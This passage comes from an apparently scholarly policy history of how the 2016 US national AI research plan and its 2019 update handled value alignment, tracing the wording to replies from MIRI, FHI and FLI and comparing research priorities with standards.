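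Two other parts of the plan do cover the robot. The entry on goal misspecification applies to any AI system. The plan also distinguishes verification, which establishes that a system meets its formal specification, from validation, which establishes that it meets its user's needs. A robot that maximizes a badly chosen reward passes verification but fails validation. The plan does not connect either point to value alignment, so a reader could easily have concluded that alignment concerned only the distant future.

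The plan assigned no agency any work on alignment. Its two formal recommendations were to develop a framework for carrying out the research strategies and to study the AI workforce. Even so, a place on the list could have brought alignment a lot of funding. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and one percent of that, or $11 million, is more than the $6.6 million Farquhar estimated the whole field spent in 2016.

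### Where the wording came from

The *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) on 27 June, listed the legal and governance implications of AI first, and safety and control third. The White House (2016) counted 161 replies. At least four of them (2.5%) came from AI-risk organizations: two from MIRI and one each from FHI and FLI. OpenAI also replied, as did CSER's co-founder Huw Price. Price cited a guess that would have been of little use to a drafter. The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much to the economy as John Maynard Keynes, but had warned that "the sign is uncertain".

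The plan lists the request among its sources, along with federal agencies, public meetings and published work. Some of the research it calls for resembles what the alignment community had proposed.

| Research in the plan | Closest idea from the alignment community's replies |
|---|---|
| Self-monitoring | MIRI: re-checking adaptive systems to confirm that they are still safe |
| Confinement | No close match in MIRI's reply or in the extracts it reprinted from others |
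| Value learning | FHI: a topic with the same name and nearly the same description |
| Values that withstand self-modification | MIRI: formal theories of how a system should reason about changing itself |

These similarities do not prove that a drafter copied FHI's reply. Value learning was already an established term, and the other two matches are loose. The subsection also omits FHI's three other topics (scalable oversight, interruptibility and reward hacking), which would be odd if a drafter had worked from the reply.

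The papers in the plan's footnote on AI safety are a better candidate. One of them is a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy of responses to catastrophic risk from AGI. In the ethics chapter, the drafters also quoted two sentences from the research priorities that FLI had promoted, including "we of course need to decide what good behavior means in each application domain". This is the only wording in the plan that certainly came from the alignment community. But the quotation is about deciding what a machine should do, and an official could agree with it without considering whether the machine would then do it.

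The entry on goal misspecification has a different source. It appears in a list of four safety challenges, and the list's footnote cites a March 2015 conference talk on the Defense Department's roadmap for autonomous systems, given more than a year before OSTP asked for comments. Because the footnote covers the whole list, the drafters may have added the term themselves. Either way, the sentence in the plan that comes closest to defining alignment does not seem to have come from the replies. Officials could reach the idea through ordinary engineering, which counts against any version of the supply-side explanation in which they depended on alignment researchers for it.

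The day after OSTP published its request, it held a workshop on safety and control with Carnegie Mellon University, which expected 17 technical experts to attend. Carnegie Mellon University (2016) illustrated the problem with a self-driving car passing through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. This example is about robustness, since the car has the right goal but has trouble achieving it. Speakers may still have raised alignment at the workshop.

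The plan does not record who wrote which passage. Jason Matheny, one of the task force's two chairs, would have recognized the subject without the replies. The subsection may owe more to his sympathy for the subject than to anything the alignment community sent in.

### What alignment researchers asked the White House for

MIRI's main reply explained alignment to officials as thoroughly as it could have in a few pages. It compared setting a system's goals to writing a tax code, where people respond to the incentives in ways lawmakers did not foresee. Officials knew that problem well, but an AI system might lack even the common sense and goodwill that taxpayers have.

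MIRI then sorted the research into three kinds:

- value specification, or designing objectives that capture what the operators intend;
- high reliability, or making sure that a system pursues its objective dependably;
- error tolerance, or making systems that stay safe when the designers have made a mistake, for example by leaving them no incentive to cause or prevent their own shutdown.

An official could have turned the third kind into a reasonable requirement, such as a duty to show that a product still shuts down on command after an update. But MIRI wrote, "we recommend against broad regulatory interventions in this space", because experts were very uncertain about the future of AI and because AI research had great potential to save lives and solve social problems. It wanted the effort to go into technical research instead. For the long term, it suggested incentives for AI designers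 to cooperate rather than race each other.

FLI's Anthony Aguirre also asked for research funding. In the extracts that MIRI reprinted, he explained that alignment "is not automatic" and listed 18 research topics. These included corrigibility and "values modeling", as well as topics that an official would have struggled to recognize, such as "concept geometry" and "computational sympathy".

Alignment researchers were not mistaken to leave requirements out of their requests in 2016, when OSTP had asked about research gaps and the field had few tests. But officials therefore never had to refuse a requirement, and they gave the researchers roughly what they had requested. MIRI called the result "very promising" and said that the White House's policy recommendations on AGI seemed reasonable, although they gave superintelligence little weight.

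Other respondents also opposed new rules on AI. In OSTP's compilation of the replies, the Software & Information Industry Association argued that AI did not need separate rules against discrimination because existing law already applied. Engine, which speaks for startups, said that rules tailored to AI would only delay its growth. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton doubted that a complex regulatory system was feasible and proposed ethical principles instead. Organized groups therefore opposed making fairness a legal requirement in 2016, but none opposed a legal requirement for alignment because nobody had proposed one.

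### Alignment was missing from the plan's section on standards

The plan's sixth strategy, on standards and benchmarks, offers one fair test of whether officials would address alignment outside research. It names ten subjects that standards should address, including safety, security, privacy and traceability, but not alignment. The closest is a standard for software engineering that would help people "monitor and control emergent behaviors", which might cover a robot that learns unwanted behavior after it is sold.

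The drafters also listed explainability and "unintended bias", but not alignment, among the things that standard metrics should measure, although the same officials had accepted all three as research subjects. The difference remained three years later in the National Science and Technology Council's report on what agencies had started since the first plan.

| Subject | Research priority, 2016 | Standard or metric proposed, 2016 | Programs named in 2019 |
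|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Yes | Yes | A Defense Department program on explainable AI |
| Fairness | Yes | Yes, for unintended bias | Grants from the National Science Foundation and Amazon |
| Security against attacks | Yes | Yes | Three, from the defense and intelligence research agencies |
| Value alignment | Yes | No | None |

Officials wanted a metric for explainability but not for alignment, probably because they had tied alignment to machines that rewrite themselves. Those machines did not exist, so nobody could write a test for them, whereas unexplained diagnoses were already a problem for doctors. Poor measurability is a weaker explanation, since explainability had no agreed definition either.

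Alignment researchers encouraged this view of their subject. FHI offered its four topics as promising ways to address "long term concerns", whereas Alex Kozak of X recommended much the same research, including work on reward hacking, for making "better and safer real-world products". A drafter who followed Kozak would have had a reason to put alignment in the section on standards.

It is unlikely that NIST left alignment off its list in 2019 because nobody there had heard of it. At least three of its staff had worked on the 2016 plan, which had a subsection on value alignment. Michael Garris sat on the task force that wrote the plan, and KC Morris and Craig Schlenoff helped to write, edit or review it. They may not have worked on that subsection or on NIST's later plan.

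### What the 2019 update added

The survival of the alignment subsection is limited evidence of support, because keeping it took no decision by anyone who cared about alignment. The update places new text at the head of each strategy and leaves most of the old text beneath it. According to the National Science and Technology Council, no respondent had asked it to remove any of the seven original strategies. Somebody did look at the footnote, because the update corrects an author's name from "K. S." in the first plan to "K. Sotala".

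The new text says that methods for evaluating and containing AI must "scale to match the capability and complexity of AI". It also calls for new safety metrics, with "safe AI objectives defined by human designers' goals". Such a metric would come close to measuring alignment, and the text does not reserve it for self-modifying machines. These additions partly supply what the 2016 standards section lacked, though they do not use the word "alignment" or cite an alignment paper for the idea.

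They still described this as something to develop. The update sets out what the government expected of its research spending overall but lets agencies choose their own projects. The programs listed under safety show what the agencies chose. The intelligence research agency that Matheny had led in 2016 announced two programs in December 2018, both for defending AI systems from attack. The Department of Transportation issued guidance on automated vehicles, and fourteen companies had published voluntary safety assessments by May 2019. The list is a selection, so it may omit smaller grants for alignment. But three years was long enough for officials to start at least one alignment program they could name, if they had considered it a priority.

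Later advocates could cite the plan. When the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied to another OSTP request in March 2022, it quoted the 2016 plan as saying that designing value alignment into systems "remains an open research area", and agreed that this research was important (GCRI, 2022). A respondent to NIST in 2019 could also have cited the plan to show that the government already counted alignment as part of AI safety. The joint group that wrote to NIST instead quoted the OECD principles, which did not include alignment.

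### Why Washington kept a passage that Brussels cut

Both passages were brief, concerned systems that might improve themselves, and asked for research without placing any duty on companies. The EU experts cut theirs anyway, so drafters did not always accept alignment when it was presented as a research topic.

Federal officials wrote the US plan and needed no agreement from outsiders, while the HLEG needed a text that 52 people with different interests could sign. The two texts were also different kinds of document. A research plan can include a speculative subject without anyone having to believe in it, since the uncertainty is a reason to study it. The EU passage was listed among the critical concerns in a set of ethics guidelines, so keeping it meant endorsing the concern.

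The White House's companion report helps to separate the effect of the kind of document from the effect of who wrote it. The same council published it in the same month as the plan, so outsiders had no more power over it than over the plan. Yet in this report, which was about policy, the council declined to let long-term concerns drive its decisions and recommended research on them instead. This suggests that the kind of document mattered even when officials did the writing. The comparison is imperfect because a different group within the council prepared the report, and it was responding to fears of superintelligence, not to a request from alignment researchers to consider a rule for a cleaning robot.
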